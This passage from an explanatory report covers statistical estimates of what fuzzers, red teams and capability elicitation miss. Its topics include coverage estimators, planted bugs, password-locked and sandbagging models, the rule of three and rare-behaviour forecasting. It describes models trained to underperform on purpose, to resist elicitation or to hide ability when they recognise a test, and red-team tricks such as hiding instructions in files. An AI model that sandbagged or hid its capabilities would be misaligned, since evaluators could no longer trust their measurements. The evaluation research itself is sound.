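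discovery probability ≈ Σ q × (f₁ ÷ n)

Here q is the chance that the fuzzer picks the seed, n is the number of inputs it has already made from that seed, and f₁ is the number of singletons among them. Suppose the fuzzer picks an old seed 60 percent of the time and a new one the other 40 percent. The old seed has produced 1 singleton in 10,000 inputs, and the new one has produced 5 in 100. The estimate is 0.6 × 0.0001 + 0.4 × 0.05, or about 2 percent. Pooling all the inputs would give 6 in 10,100, or about 0.06 percent.

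The 2021 paper claimed that engineers could use these estimators to decide with confidence when to stop. Lee and Böhme later tested this by running a greybox fuzzer on eight widely used programs for 24 hours, repeating the runs 20 times, and comparing the estimates with how often further inputs actually covered new code. The reset estimator was too low on every program, by a factor of about 100 at best and 2,600 on average. As they write the formula, it divides the recent singletons by the number of inputs in the whole campaign, which may explain part of the shortfall.

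The mean local estimator was too high on every program, by a factor of about 70 on average. One cause was that new seeds get a high default value until the fuzzer has used them. On three programs the average error exceeded 1, so the estimated probability must sometimes have been above 100 percent. The mean local estimator's errors are safer than the reset estimator's because they lead to too much testing rather than too little, but a tester who relied on it might never stop.

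### When discoveries come in groups

The standard estimate can also be wrong without adaptive bias, in which case it is too high. One input often reaches many pieces of new code at once, because the code behind a rarely passed check runs only when an input passes that check. The Good-Turing estimate counts each piece separately.

Lee and Böhme give the example of an imaginary program with a short, common route and a very long, rare one. After 99 inputs there are 4 singletons, so the estimate is 4 percent. The hundredth input takes the long route for the first time, which raises the number of singletons to 1,021 and the estimate to 10.21, an impossible value for a probability. Their alternative, which builds on a formula by Ma and Chao, counts inputs instead of pieces of code:

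discovery probability ≈ inputs that contain at least one singleton ÷ all inputs

In the example, 3 of the 100 inputs contain a singleton, so the estimate is 3 percent.

They tested both formulas on the same eight programs, with the fuzzer's feedback turned off. In one 24-hour run on FreeType, which processes fonts, all 425 singletons came from only 59 inputs. When the fuzzer then ran the same number of inputs again, 58 of the new inputs covered new code. Across the eight programs, the new estimate's median error was about a fifth of the standard estimate's. On the database program SQLite, the true discovery probability fell to one in a thousand after about 6 minutes. The new estimate reached that level after 7 minutes, while the standard estimate took almost 6 hours.

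The same correction reduced the mean local estimator's average overestimate with greybox fuzzing from a factor of 70 to a factor of 33, which was not enough. The overestimate fell from a factor of 28 to about 2 on SQLite but barely changed on the compression library zlib, where the estimate was still about 600 times too high.

Adaptive bias makes the standard estimate too low and grouped discoveries make it too high, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out. Even a good estimate of the discovery probability may be a poor guide to the risk of bugs. Most new code doesn't contain a bug, so the discovery probability is a very loose upper limit on that risk. On four programs in which blackbox fuzzing found crashes, the average error was 39 to 348 times the true residual risk for the new estimate and 124 to 3,557 times for the standard one.

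Red-team discoveries can also come in groups. Suppose one trick makes a model drop its refusals, and it then gives 40 previously unseen kinds of harmful answer in a single conversation. Counting failure modes adds 40 singletons to the estimate, while counting conversations adds only one. The count of conversations better indicates how likely the next conversation is to reveal something new.

### Estimating all the code a fuzzer could reach

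Testers also want to know the reachable coverage, the total amount of code a fuzzer would cover if it ran forever. Waiting for coverage to level off doesn't work. In week-long campaigns on 32 programs, Liyanage and colleagues could identify a final plateau for only one. On 22 of the programs, each tenfold increase in running time added about the same amount of coverage.

They tested seven estimators of the total, including versions of Chao's formula and the jackknife. Five of the test programs were so small that the fuzzer soon covered everything it could reach. After an initial period, six of the seven estimators were within 15 percent of the true total on average, and usually above it. Before that, the estimates were too low, and they stayed too low while the fuzzer was stuck on a difficult check.

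Nobody knew the true totals for six real programs, but the researchers could compare early estimates with what the fuzzer covered later. The table shows averages from 30 campaigns, counted in basic blocks, which are runs of instructions with no branches.

| Program | Covered after a day | Estimated total after a day, lowest to highest | Covered after a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| ffmpeg | 15,296 | 15,362–17,237 | 22,555 |
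| freetype2 | 6,294 | 6,439–7,068 | 7,204 |
| gif2png | 486 | 486 | 506 |
| jasper | 3,959 | 4,004–4,517 | 4,584 |
| jsoncpp | 1,113 | 1,113 | 1,124 |
| readelf | 2,716 | 2,782–3,105 | 3,056 |

On five of the six programs, the fuzzer passed even the highest estimate within the week. The results for gif2png and jsoncpp are the most worrying, because all seven estimators wrongly indicated that nothing was left to find. Chao's formula gives only a lower limit, so the fuzzer passing it is unsurprising, but the jackknife estimates were also too low.

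More data didn't always bring the estimators closer together. For ffmpeg, the estimates after a week ranged from 22,685 to 75,424.

Adaptive bias can't be the whole explanation, because very rare items are hard to count even when the search never learns. Liyanage and colleagues also simulated campaigns in which each block had a fixed probability of being reached, based on how often the real campaigns had reached it. The estimates eventually came within 3 percent of the total, but they contained almost no information about it until the number of inputs was about a tenth of the number needed to reach every block.

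Programs have a known upper limit. The source code of gif2png has 700 basic blocks, so the total must be between 506 and 700. Evaluators have no such limit for a language model's failure modes.

Later work has not settled how far the estimates can be trusted. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues, 2025) is a registered report, a plan published before the researchers have results, so it contains no error figures. They plan to test the estimators on 100 generated programs with known totals, averaging 100,000 lines of code each. They also plan to check whether estimates for 32 real programs change when the analyst groups inputs by different lengths of time, which shouldn't matter if the estimators are reliable.

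*Better Distributional Fit Does Not Improve Reachable Coverage Estimation in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) fitted six statistical distributions to data from seven programs. The best-fitting distribution gave estimates no more accurate than those of existing methods. The paper describes the existing methods' estimates as often too high, but they were too low in the 2023 tests on real programs, so an evaluator can't correct them by always adjusting in the same direction.

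### The singleton-doubleton criterion

Some researchers hope that adaptive bias will fade if the fuzzer runs for long enough. Liyanage proposed in a 2023 doctoral thesis that testers wait until the number of items seen once, f₁, equals the number seen twice, f₂. The hypothesis is that from then on, feedback adds little and the number of unseen items is at most f₁.

If all items are equally common, Chao's formula, f₁² ÷ (2 × f₂), gives the expected number of unseen items, where f₁ is the number of items seen once and f₂ the number seen twice. When f₁ and f₂ are equal, the result is half of f₁. With 1,000 items, this happens when about 271 have appeared once, 271 twice and 135 not at all.

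But suppose there are also 10,000 items that each have a one-in-a-million chance of appearing at any time during the search. The search would almost certainly find none of them, so f₁ and f₂ would stay the same, but the number of unseen items would be 10,135, far above the supposed limit of 271. Attanayake and colleagues accept that the criterion can fail for some programs but hypothesize that such programs are rare.

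Their registered report proposes two tests of this. One compares estimates from the same fuzzer with its feedback turned on and off, to see whether they agree when f₁ equals f₂. The other uses ten generated programs with known totals. They plan 30 week-long campaigns per program, and longer ones if f₁ and f₂ are not equal by then. They also note that adaptive bias might shrink and then grow again, in which case reaching f₁ = f₂ would offer little protection. The team presented the design in early 2026 but does not appear to have published results.

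### Red teams that refine what worked

Once a red team discovers it can hide instructions in files, its earlier chat prompts are no longer a good guide to what it will find next. A fuzzer that has just got past a check has the same problem with its earlier inputs.

Refining an attack can also make the estimate misleadingly low. Suppose a team makes 1,000 varied attempts and finds 10 singletons (failure modes seen exactly once), so the estimated chance that the next attempt finds a new failure mode is 1 percent. The team then tries 4,000 rewordings of one successful attack, all of which produce the same known failure. The estimate drops to 10 in 5,000, or 0.2 percent. That may be accurate if the team keeps rewording the same attack, but if it returns to varied attempts, its chance of finding something new is still about 1 percent.

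For language models, this argument is based on how the estimators work, not on experimental results. The fuzzing studies all tested ordinary software, and the error could be much larger or smaller for a red team. Li and colleagues tested an unseen-species estimator on language models in their work on KnowSum, but they kept the prompt fixed. Their accurate short-range predictions support using such estimators when sampling is fixed, but don't show what happens when the search learns from its finds.

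A red team also needs a substitute for the link between new code and new bugs, because it has no record of which parts of a model's behaviour it has covered. It could count every new kind of behaviour, harmful or harmless. Every new harmful behaviour would then count as a discovery, so the upper limit would still hold by definition. But the limit would probably be loose, and it would depend on how the reviewer decides which behaviours are the same.

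### Running a fixed sample alongside the search

Evaluators don't have to choose between a search that learns and one they can analyse. Attanayake and colleagues plan to run the fuzzer in both modes from the same seeds and measure adaptive bias as the difference in new finds from the next input:

adaptive bias = new finds with feedback − new finds without feedback

A red team could similarly reserve part of its budget for prompts drawn at random from a source such as every combination of 500 harmful requests and 20 known attack techniques. It would have to define the source before the search starts and leave it unchanged whatever the results. The random draws and the adaptive search would need to use the same model, verifier and rule for grouping failures.

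The Good-Turing estimate then works for the fixed sample, within its usual limits. The sample also provides a check on the adaptive search, as long as the adaptive team doesn't see the sample's results. Suppose the fixed sample contains 200 failing responses, and 170 of them show failure modes that the adaptive team also found. The team has found the failure modes behind about 85 percent of the failures from this source, with a 95 percent range of roughly 79 to 89 percent. Changes in the team's methods don't affect the validity of this estimate, because the calculation uses only the team's final list of failure modes.

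Common failure modes count for more in that 85 percent, so it isn't the share of all failure modes that the team found. It also leaves out failures that the fixed source can't trigger. In the web-request example, a blackbox fuzzer would need about a trillion inputs to find a crash that a greybox fuzzer could find in about a million. A fixed sample of prompts could likewise miss an attack that works only after several rounds of refinement.

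To cover such attacks, the team could freeze its methods at the end of the search and draw a new random sample of attempts from them, without learning from the results. An estimate from this sample would apply to the attacks the team had developed by then, but not to any it might find if it started learning again.

Starting over may improve the search. Schiller (2026) found that periodically restarting a greybox fuzzer improved its exploration and uncovered more bugs, because the way such fuzzers choose which inputs to keep can hold the search back. A red team could similarly have some members start again without the earlier notes. An evaluator could then compare the separate lists of finds for overlap, although teammates would probably bring many of the same habits to each attempt.

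## Can planted items show how much an elicitation method finds?

An evaluator can plant some items before a search and count how many of them the search recovers. Software engineers call this seeding. Part of the total is then known in advance, unlike in estimates based on overlap or singletons, which start from what the search finds.

Suppose an evaluator plants 20 items, and a team that doesn't know what they are recovers 15. The team's recall on the planted items is 75 percent. If it also finds 45 natural items, and those are 75 percent of the natural items too, there are about 60:

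natural items = planted items × natural finds ÷ planted finds = 20 × 45 ÷ 15 = 60

This is the Lincoln-Petersen estimate, with planting in place of the first search. With 20 planted items, the 95 percent range for the team's recall is 51 to 91 percent, so the total could be between about 49 and 88. If the evaluator planted 200 items and the team recovered 150, the range for the total would narrow to about 56 to 66.

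Planting more items doesn't help if natural items are harder to find than planted ones. Let *e* be the team's recall on natural items divided by its recall on planted items. Then

natural items = natural finds ÷ (recall on planted items × *e*)

The estimate is 60 if *e* is 1, 120 if *e* is 0.5, and 600 if *e* is 0.1. The evaluator can't tell from the search results which estimate is right, because calculating *e* requires knowing the recall on natural items, which is what the evaluator was trying to find out.

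### Radar screens, programs and search engines

Around 1970, Gerald Weinberg, who wrote about the psychology of programming, suggested planting errors in programs to train and motivate testers. He borrowed the idea from air defence, where the system showed radar operators artificial aircraft to keep them alert during hours of watching their screens. Weinberg conceded that artificial bugs could not be as realistic as artificial aircraft.

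In 1972, Harlan Mills of IBM turned seeding into a way of estimating how many faults a program contains. Pfleeger (1998), in *Software Quality*, gives the example of a team that finds 70 of 100 planted faults, which suggests that about 30 percent of the real faults are still in the program. Pfleeger objects that nobody knows what a program's typical faults are before finding them, so representative ones are hard to plant. Testers can copy faults from earlier projects, but only if those projects were similar.

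Pfleeger also describes a formula for the confidence that a program has no faults, for use when a test finds all S planted faults and no real ones:

confidence = S ÷ (S + 1)

With 10 planted faults, the confidence is 10/11, or 91 percent, and 98 percent confidence requires 49. The formula follows from assuming that the program has exactly one real fault, which is as easy to find as the 10 planted ones. Each of the 11 faults is equally likely to be found last, so there is a 1 in 11 chance that the real fault is still missing when the tenth planted one turns up. The 91 percent is the chance that the test would have caught a single real fault. The probability that the program has no faults, which is how Pfleeger interprets the 91 percent, also depends on how likely the program was to have faults before the test.

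A 1998 proposal applied the same idea to search engines. The evaluator would hide documents known in advance, called "needles", and count how many a search returned. The result would depend on how the evaluator wrote the needles. For example, most of the systems that searched AQUAINT would probably have found needles that repeated the words of the topic's title and missed those that didn't.

*Fault-Based Testing* (2007), a textbook chapter, compares planted and real software faults to two kinds of fish, chub and trout. Wildlife officers can estimate the number of chub in a lake by tagging some and checking what share of a later catch is tagged. They can't use the chub figures to estimate the number of trout unless trout are equally easy to catch. They could tag trout too, but a software tester can't put a real fault back and forget about it. According to the chapter, the estimate is also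 invalid if anglers use special bait for chub, or if testers design their tests to detect the planted faults.

### How planted bugs compare with real ones

In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, Leek (2022) describes a large test of the assumption that planted and real bugs are equally easy to find. Eight fuzzers searched 20 programs containing planted bugs, using more than 80 years of processor time. The programs also contained 50 real bugs listed in public vulnerability records, and no fuzzer found any of them. The seeding formula would therefore give an estimate of zero real bugs, however many planted ones the fuzzers found. The results for planted and real bugs probably differed because the planted bugs were in very different places from the real ones, relative to the main path that fuzzers take through a program. Newer planting tools had made planted bugs harder to find, but these were still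 significantly easier to find than the real ones.

In the 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, AI systems searched 54 million lines of code in which DARPA had planted 70 vulnerabilities. DARPA reports that the systems found 54 of these, as well as 18 real ones that nobody had planted. The seeding formula gives 70 × 18 ÷ 54, or about 23 real vulnerabilities in total, which would mean that only about 5 remained. That is hard to believe for so much code, given that Revelio found 19 new ones in seven well-tested projects.

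If planted bugs are easier to find than real ones, then, apart from sampling error, a search's recall on planted bugs is an upper limit on its recall on real bugs, and the estimated number of real bugs is a lower limit. Evaluators could use these limits if they had evidence that the planted items were easier to find.

### GUITAR-Bench

In *GUITAR-Bench*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to make planted defects more realistic. They collected 3,595 fixes that programmers had made to the interfaces of real applications and used AI models to distil them into 26 defect patterns. A model then planted defects of these kinds in 20 web apps, in roughly the same proportions as among the real fixes. The researchers checked that each defect worked by running the same steps on a clean copy of the app and a defective one. People then reviewed 103 defects and kept 95.

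An AI agent gets a running app, up to 300 actions such as clicks and scrolls, and a general instruction to report anything wrong. The best agent, Claude Code with the model Opus 5.5, found 69 of the 95 defects, or 72.6 percent. The same model found 42.1 percent with a simpler scaffold. The other five models, all using the simpler scaffold, found between 6.3 and 27.4 percent.

All seven agents together found 77 defects and missed 18, so Claude Code's relative recall was 69 out of 77, or 90 percent.

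Because the researchers knew where each defect was, they could also see how an agent missed it. Claude Code brought 90 of the 95 defects onto the screen, triggered 79 and recognised 69 as wrong. In one app, a converter turned 421 into the Roman numeral CDXX, which is 420. An agent tried the converter and noted that it worked normally. An evaluator who has only a list of the defects found can't tell whether the agent never reached a missed defect or reached it without recognising it.

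The apps also had natural defects, so the planted list did not cover everything wrong with them. About 163 of Claude Code's 237 reports matched no planted defect. Wang and colleagues checked 20 of these and found that 11 described real defects, eight in AI-generated imitations of commercial products such as Gmail and three in open-source projects. If the other unmatched reports are similar, about 90 of the 163 are correct. The seeding formula would then give 90 ÷ 0.726, or about 124 natural defects, which is more than the researchers planted. This estimate is very rough. It would be too high if several reports describe the same defect, and too low if natural defects are harder to find than planted ones.

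Planting bugs taken from real fixes is better than inventing bugs, but somebody had to notice those bugs to fix them. Bugs that nobody has noticed may be of other kinds.

### Nine planted vulnerabilities

A search's recall can be meaningless if the search was designed around the planted items. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) wrote a program of about 550 lines with nine vulnerabilities, each of a different type. They searched it with a team of agents running a small model (1.2 billion parameters). In the assisted version, the agents also had pattern-matching rules, hand-written test inputs and a tool that detects memory errors, and this pipeline found all nine vulnerabilities.

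The researchers then removed the rules and hand-written inputs. The model pointed to the right line of code for two of the nine vulnerabilities and named the correct type for only one. None of the inputs it wrote caused a crash, so no vulnerabilities were verified that way.

| Set-up | Vulnerabilities found (of 9) |
|---|---|
| Assisted pipeline | 9 |
| Model alone, by the line it cited | 2 |
| Model alone, by a crash | 0 |

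The seeding formula would give the assisted pipeline a recall of 100 percent and an estimate of no remaining vulnerabilities in any program it searched. But Riegler and colleagues had revised the pipeline over five versions while testing it on these same nine vulnerabilities, so it was tuned to the items used to score it. An early version scored 100 percent because it read the names of the vulnerability types from comments in the code. Riegler and colleagues accept that finding nine out of nine is weak evidence of how the pipeline would perform on other software.

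They put more weight on the gap between the two set-ups, which used the same model and target. Rules and hand-written inputs accounted for most of the finds, and the only one credited to the model duplicated something another component had already found, so it would be wrong to report the pipeline's score as the model's own ability. The model's failure on its own is also easier to interpret than the pipeline's success, because nobody had tuned the model to these vulnerabilities and it couldn't trigger any of them.

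### Capabilities hidden behind a password

Researchers can also plant a capability in a language model. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well on a task when the prompt contains a password, and like a much weaker model otherwise. They did this because people know of too few natural elicitation failures to study them systematically.

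The password solves the problem of the unknown ceiling for these models, since it shows how well the model can do. An evaluator who tries to bring out the ability without the password can calculate

share recovered = (score after elicitation − locked score) ÷ (score with password − locked score)

If a model scores 20 percent when locked, 70 percent with the password and 60 percent after elicitation, the method has recovered 40 of the 50 hidden points, or 80 percent.

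Greenblatt and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as writing code, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Fine-tuning was less reliable with poor examples, and evaluators may have no good ones if a model's hidden ability exceeds that of the people writing the examples.

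*The Elicitation Game* (2025) compared more methods on multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects and on programming problems. The researchers used ordinary password-locked models and models they had trained to resist elicitation. They tried several kinds of prompting, fine-tuning, and activation steering, which changes a model's internal signals while it runs. On the multiple-choice questions, prompting brought out the hidden ability in both types of model, but steering did not. On the programming problems, only fine-tuning worked on the resistant models. Combining methods seemed to help. The researchers concluded that evaluators should fine-tune whenever they can.

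A later test on the same two types of model doesn't fully support that conclusion. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) used a base version of Mistral and one trained to follow instructions. The table gives accuracy without the password, in percent.

| Method | Ordinary lock, base | Ordinary lock, instruction-trained | Resistant, base | Resistant, instruction-trained |
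|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 58 | 51 | 27 | 28 |
| Starting the model's answer for it | 57 | 50 | 61 | 25 |
| Fine-tuning a small add-on | 39 | 21 | 55 | 34 |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 28 | 18 | 58 | 29 |
| Random noise added to the model | 16 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Adjusting selected components (the paper's own method) | 52 | 52 | 57 | 39 |

On three of the four models, the better of the two prompting methods beat both kinds of standard fine-tuning. Fine-tuning may have done worse partly because it used too few training examples. In a separate test, the researchers told the model Qwen3-32B to underperform and then fine-tuned it on general-knowledge questions. Its accuracy averaged 64 percent with 4 examples and varied widely between attempts, but rose to 74 percent with 16 examples and varied much less.

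The table gives accuracies, which an evaluator would have to compare with the locked and password scores to find the share recovered. But the ranking of the methods clearly depends on the planted item. Five worked examples scored highest on one model, but on the resistant base model they scored less than half as much as starting the answer. An evaluator who tested methods on only one of these models could easily choose the wrong method for another.

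Planting several capabilities in the same model may add less information than it seems to. Greenblatt and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to reveal one locked capability could also unlock others, even ones with different passwords. If an evaluator plants 20 capabilities and a method unlocks either all or none, the evaluator learns about as much as from planting one.

The researchers in these experiments also knew that a hidden capability existed. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested evaluators who didn't. One team trained five models, some of which underperformed on certain tests, and a second team had to identify them. Prompting did not reliably bring out the hidden performance. Training on a single correct example of the task restored full performance in all the underperforming models, but it also improved some of the ordinary ones. Even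 when the second team could use training, it classified only two of the five models correctly.

Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to elicit than models that underperform without being deliberately trained to. A high recovery rate on locked models therefore only weakly supports a safety argument that elicitation would have revealed any dangerous ability.

### When a search misses planted items

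A search that fails to recover a planted item is more informative, provided the evaluator has checked that the item works, for example by entering the password for a locked model. The failure proves that the method can miss something that is there, and this conclusion requires no assumptions about natural items. If planted items are at least as easy to find as natural ones, a method that recovers only 30 percent of them probably misses most natural ones too.

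Failure to find a planted item is weaker evidence against the method if someone made the item unusually hard to find. A method that can't draw out a capability from a model trained to resist elicitation may still work on an ordinary model that has only misunderstood a question.

In the invented campaign, suppose the developer had planted 20 failure modes in a copy of the model before team A searched it, and an ordinary chat message could trigger any of them. Team A finds 15 of the 20, or 75 percent, along with its 40 natural ones, so the seeding formula gives 40 ÷ 0.75, or about 53 natural failure modes. But the four teams together found 81, so A's recall on natural failure modes was at most 40 out of 81, or 49 percent, which means the planted ones were easier for A to find. Training the copy may also have changed its other behaviour, in which case some of the 40 might not occur in the original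 model.

Suppose the developer had also planted 5 failure modes that only instructions hidden in files could trigger, and A recovered none of them. Five misses would not prove that A misses every failure of this kind, since its true recall could still be as high as 45 percent, but they would have given the developer a reason to use a team like the fourth one much earlier. The developer could plant these items only because it had already thought of hiding instructions in files, and planting could not have tested for a kind of attack it had never imagined.

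## What does a search that finds nothing prove?

Overlaps, singletons and recovered planted items are all counts of things that somebody found, so a search that finds no item of the kind sought, known as a null result, leaves nothing to count. Two empty lists can't overlap, and with no singletons the Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass is zero, even though the search hasn't proved that nothing is left. A null result can still put an upper limit on how often a failure happens, as long as the evaluator knows where the tests came from.

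### The rule of three

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to a share *p* of the prompts from some source. The chance that *n* independent prompts all get harmless answers is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of *p* that would leave only a 5 percent chance of such a clean result:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, or about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

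*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

The rule of three says that if none of n prompts draws a harmful answer, the 95 percent upper limit on the rate of harmful answers is about 3/n. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, so a model that answers all of them harmlessly has an upper limit of about 0.6 percent, or 1 in 174. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule for samples larger than 30. For only 10 prompts, the rule gives 30 percent, while the exact formula gives 26 percent.

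The rule comes from medicine. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975 and says that drug regulators require it for side effects not seen in any trial. Eypasch and colleagues wrote for surgeons, some of whom claimed that their keyhole operations had caused no deaths or complications.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, retell an example from 1983. A contrast agent used in X-ray imaging causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. Doctors give a new agent to 167 patients, and none has a serious reaction. The upper limit on the new agent's rate of serious reactions is 1.8 percent, 12 times the old agent's rate. If the new agent were as risky as the old one, the chance of seeing no serious reactions in 167 patients would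 still be 78 percent.

The probability that the true rate is below the limit also depends on what people had reason to believe before the test, so it is not the same as the 95 percent. Winkler and colleagues consider someone who expected the new agent to be about as risky as the old one and was 95 percent sure that its rate was below 0.75 percent. After the test on 167 patients, that person could be 95 percent sure that the rate was below 0.11 percent, a sixteenth of the rule-of-three limit. An AI developer could similarly start from the failure rate of its previous model, but that rate is a weak guide if the new model has abilities the old one lacked.

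An upper limit isn't always the cautious figure to use, either. The newborn daughter of one of these three researchers was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for a disorder that affects about 1 baby in 250,000. The programme had already produced about 13,000 correct negatives. If the test's false-alarm rate were at the rule-of-three limit, her chance of having the disorder would have been about 2 percent. With the researchers' best estimate of the rate, 1 in 14,000, it was 5 percent. Evaluators face the same problem when an automated judge that has never raised a false alarm flags its first dangerous output. If they assume the highest plausible false-alarm rate, they will take the warning less seriously.

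### When the true limit is higher than 3/n

When a trial reports no adverse events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises, reviewers should ask how many patients the researchers studied, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked. The rule of three accounts only for the number of patients. If a judge recognises only half of a model's harmful answers, the rule's upper limit on the rate of harmful answers doubles, so 520 apparently clean answers are consistent with a rate as high as about 1.2 percent.

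The prompts also have to be independent. Benchmark writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one of them will probably refuse the others. Kaur applies a standard correction from survey research:

effective number of prompts = *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

Here *m* is the number of prompts in each group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. With groups of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones, and the limit rises from 0.6 to about 2 percent. Kaur treats this as a rough guide and recommends modeling the correlation statistically for the final figure.

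Published results often leave out the numbers needed for this. Kaur reviewed nine documents that AI developers had released about their models and found only one harm rate with an exact count of both failures and tests. It came from Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2, which lists 4 flagged prompts out of 328. But Anthropic sampled five answers to each prompt, and in one flagged case about half the answers were bad. Readers can calculate the share of prompts that produced a harmful answer, but not the share of answers that were harmful, which matters more to users.

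### How much a clean result should change anyone's mind

Suppose a developer says that new safety training has halved a model's rate of harmful answers, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. An evaluator sends the model 520 prompts and gets no harmful answers. If the training did nothing, the chance of this result was 0.999^520, or 59 percent. If it worked, the chance was 0.9995^520, or 77 percent. Kaur measures the strength of the evidence by the ratio of the two:

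likelihood ratio = ((1 − higher rate) ÷ (1 − lower rate))^*n* = (0.999 ÷ 0.9995)^520 = 0.77

The evaluator multiplies the odds that the model has the higher rate by this number. If the two rates seemed equally likely before the test, the probability of the higher one falls from 50 to 44 percent. Even if the alternative were that the model never gives a harmful answer, that probability would fall only to 37 percent.

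The same 520 prompts are much more useful for common failures. When an evaluator is deciding whether the failure rate is 1 in 100 or 1 in 200, a clean result divides the odds of the higher rate by almost 14. The table gives Kaur's figures for the number of clean prompts an evaluator needs. The last two columns compare each rate with a rate half as high.

| Harm rate | To have a 95% chance of seeing a harmful answer | To halve the odds of this rate | To divide the odds by 10 |
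|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 138 | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1,386 | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 13,862 | 46,049 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 138,629 | 460,514 |

Kaur examined eight public test sets, the largest of which has 2,100 prompts. Most are big enough to detect failures that happen once in 100 prompts, but none is close to big enough for failures that happen once in 10,000. The number of prompts an evaluator needs also depends on how bad a mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, an evaluator who starts with even odds that the model is unsafe should want to divide those odds by 100. That takes 915 prompts without a failure if an unsafe model would fail once in 100 prompts, and about 92,000 if it would fail once in 10,000.

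Kaur also asks whether a clean result is stronger evidence than a single harmful answer. With rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, one harmful answer among 520 multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 1.54, while a clean result divides them by 1.30, so the harmful answer is stronger evidence. For a comparison with half the rate, the two are equally strong when the higher rate is about

ln 2 ÷ *n* = 0.693 ÷ 520 = 1.33 in 1,000

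Above that rate, a clean result changes the odds more. Kaur uses this to defend benchmarks against critics who consider them nearly worthless. The mathematics is right but easy to misread. A clean result outweighs contrary evidence from one harmful answer only if the higher rate is between 1.33 and 2.67 in 1,000. Above 2.67 in 1,000, one harmful answer among 520 is also evidence for the lower rate. A model with a rate of 1 in 100 would give about five harmful answers on average, so seeing only one is a fairly good result.

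This comparison concerns only how often a model fails, since one reproduced example nearly settles whether it can.

### One campaign or 4,400 prompts

A skilled red team can learn more from a failed attack than a benchmark can from thousands of harmless answers. Suppose an elicitation method succeeds on 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of safe ones. If it fails on a new model, the likelihood ratio is

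(1 − 0.9) ÷ (1 − 0.1) = 1/9

Lowering the probability that the model is unsafe from 50 to 10 percent means dividing the odds by 9. In the comparison between rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, each clean benchmark prompt reduces the odds by only about 0.05 percent, so this takes about ln 9 ÷ 0.0005, or 4,400, prompts.

The method's advantage comes from the gap between its two success rates. If it also worked on 85 percent of safe models, a failure would give a ratio of only 0.10 ÷ 0.15, or 2/3. Five independent failures would then divide the odds by 7.6, a smaller reduction than one failure of the first method gives. Kaur therefore considers a method's success rate on unsafe models uninformative on its own, although researchers usually publish only that rate.

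One trial here means a whole campaign. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, adapting each to the last answer, has run one trial, because the prompts depend on each other. A second trial requires someone else to start again without the first expert's notes. Kaur multiplies the ratios from such repeats, so two failures would divide the odds by 81.

That is too generous if the method always fails on some unsafe models. Suppose it works every time on 90 percent of unsafe models and never on the other 10 percent. A second failed campaign then adds no evidence that a model is safe, because it would miss the same unsafe models as the first. Similarly, in bug searches by Paina and colleagues, when one model had missed a bug nine times, other models usually missed it too.

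The 90 and 10 percent are Kaur's illustrations, not measurements. To measure the first rate, evaluators need a positive control, a model known to have the dangerous capability. Password-locked models could serve, but Taylor and colleagues warned that they may be unusually easy to elicit, which would make the measured rate too high. The rate would also be too high if the new model can recognise a test and hide its ability but the control can't.

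The second rate is harder to measure, as Kaur acknowledges. Measuring it requires models known to be safe, and if evaluators could reliably identify those, they would not need the method. Evaluators could instead assume the rate is high, which errs on the side of caution by making the evidence look weaker than it may be.

Evaluators would need many reference models, even if each one were good. Suppose a method succeeds on 9 of 10 unsafe models and 1 of 10 safe ones. At those rates, a failed campaign would multiply the odds that a model is unsafe by 1/9. But the 95 percent confidence intervals for the success rates are 55 to 99.7 percent on unsafe models and 0.3 to 45 percent on safe ones. Within those intervals, a failed campaign could divide the odds by as little as 1.2 or as much as about 400. A developer with one or two reference models can't justify a ratio of 1/9.

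### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

The rule of three doesn't use all the information in a harmless answer. Models choose their words partly at random, so a model that refuses a prompt once may give a harmful answer on the thousandth attempt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five small models without any tricks to get around refusals. Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6 percent of the requests when it answered each one once, and to 74 percent at least once when it answered each one 10,000 times.

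In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, use this variation to predict failures in a large deployment from a small test. They start with each query's elicitation probability, the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Two refused queries may have probabilities of one in a hundred and one in a billion, and the first is a much stronger warning.

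Much of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. Let Q(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only 1 query in *n* exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that its logarithm roughly follows a power law:

−log Q(*n*) = C × *n*^(−*k*)

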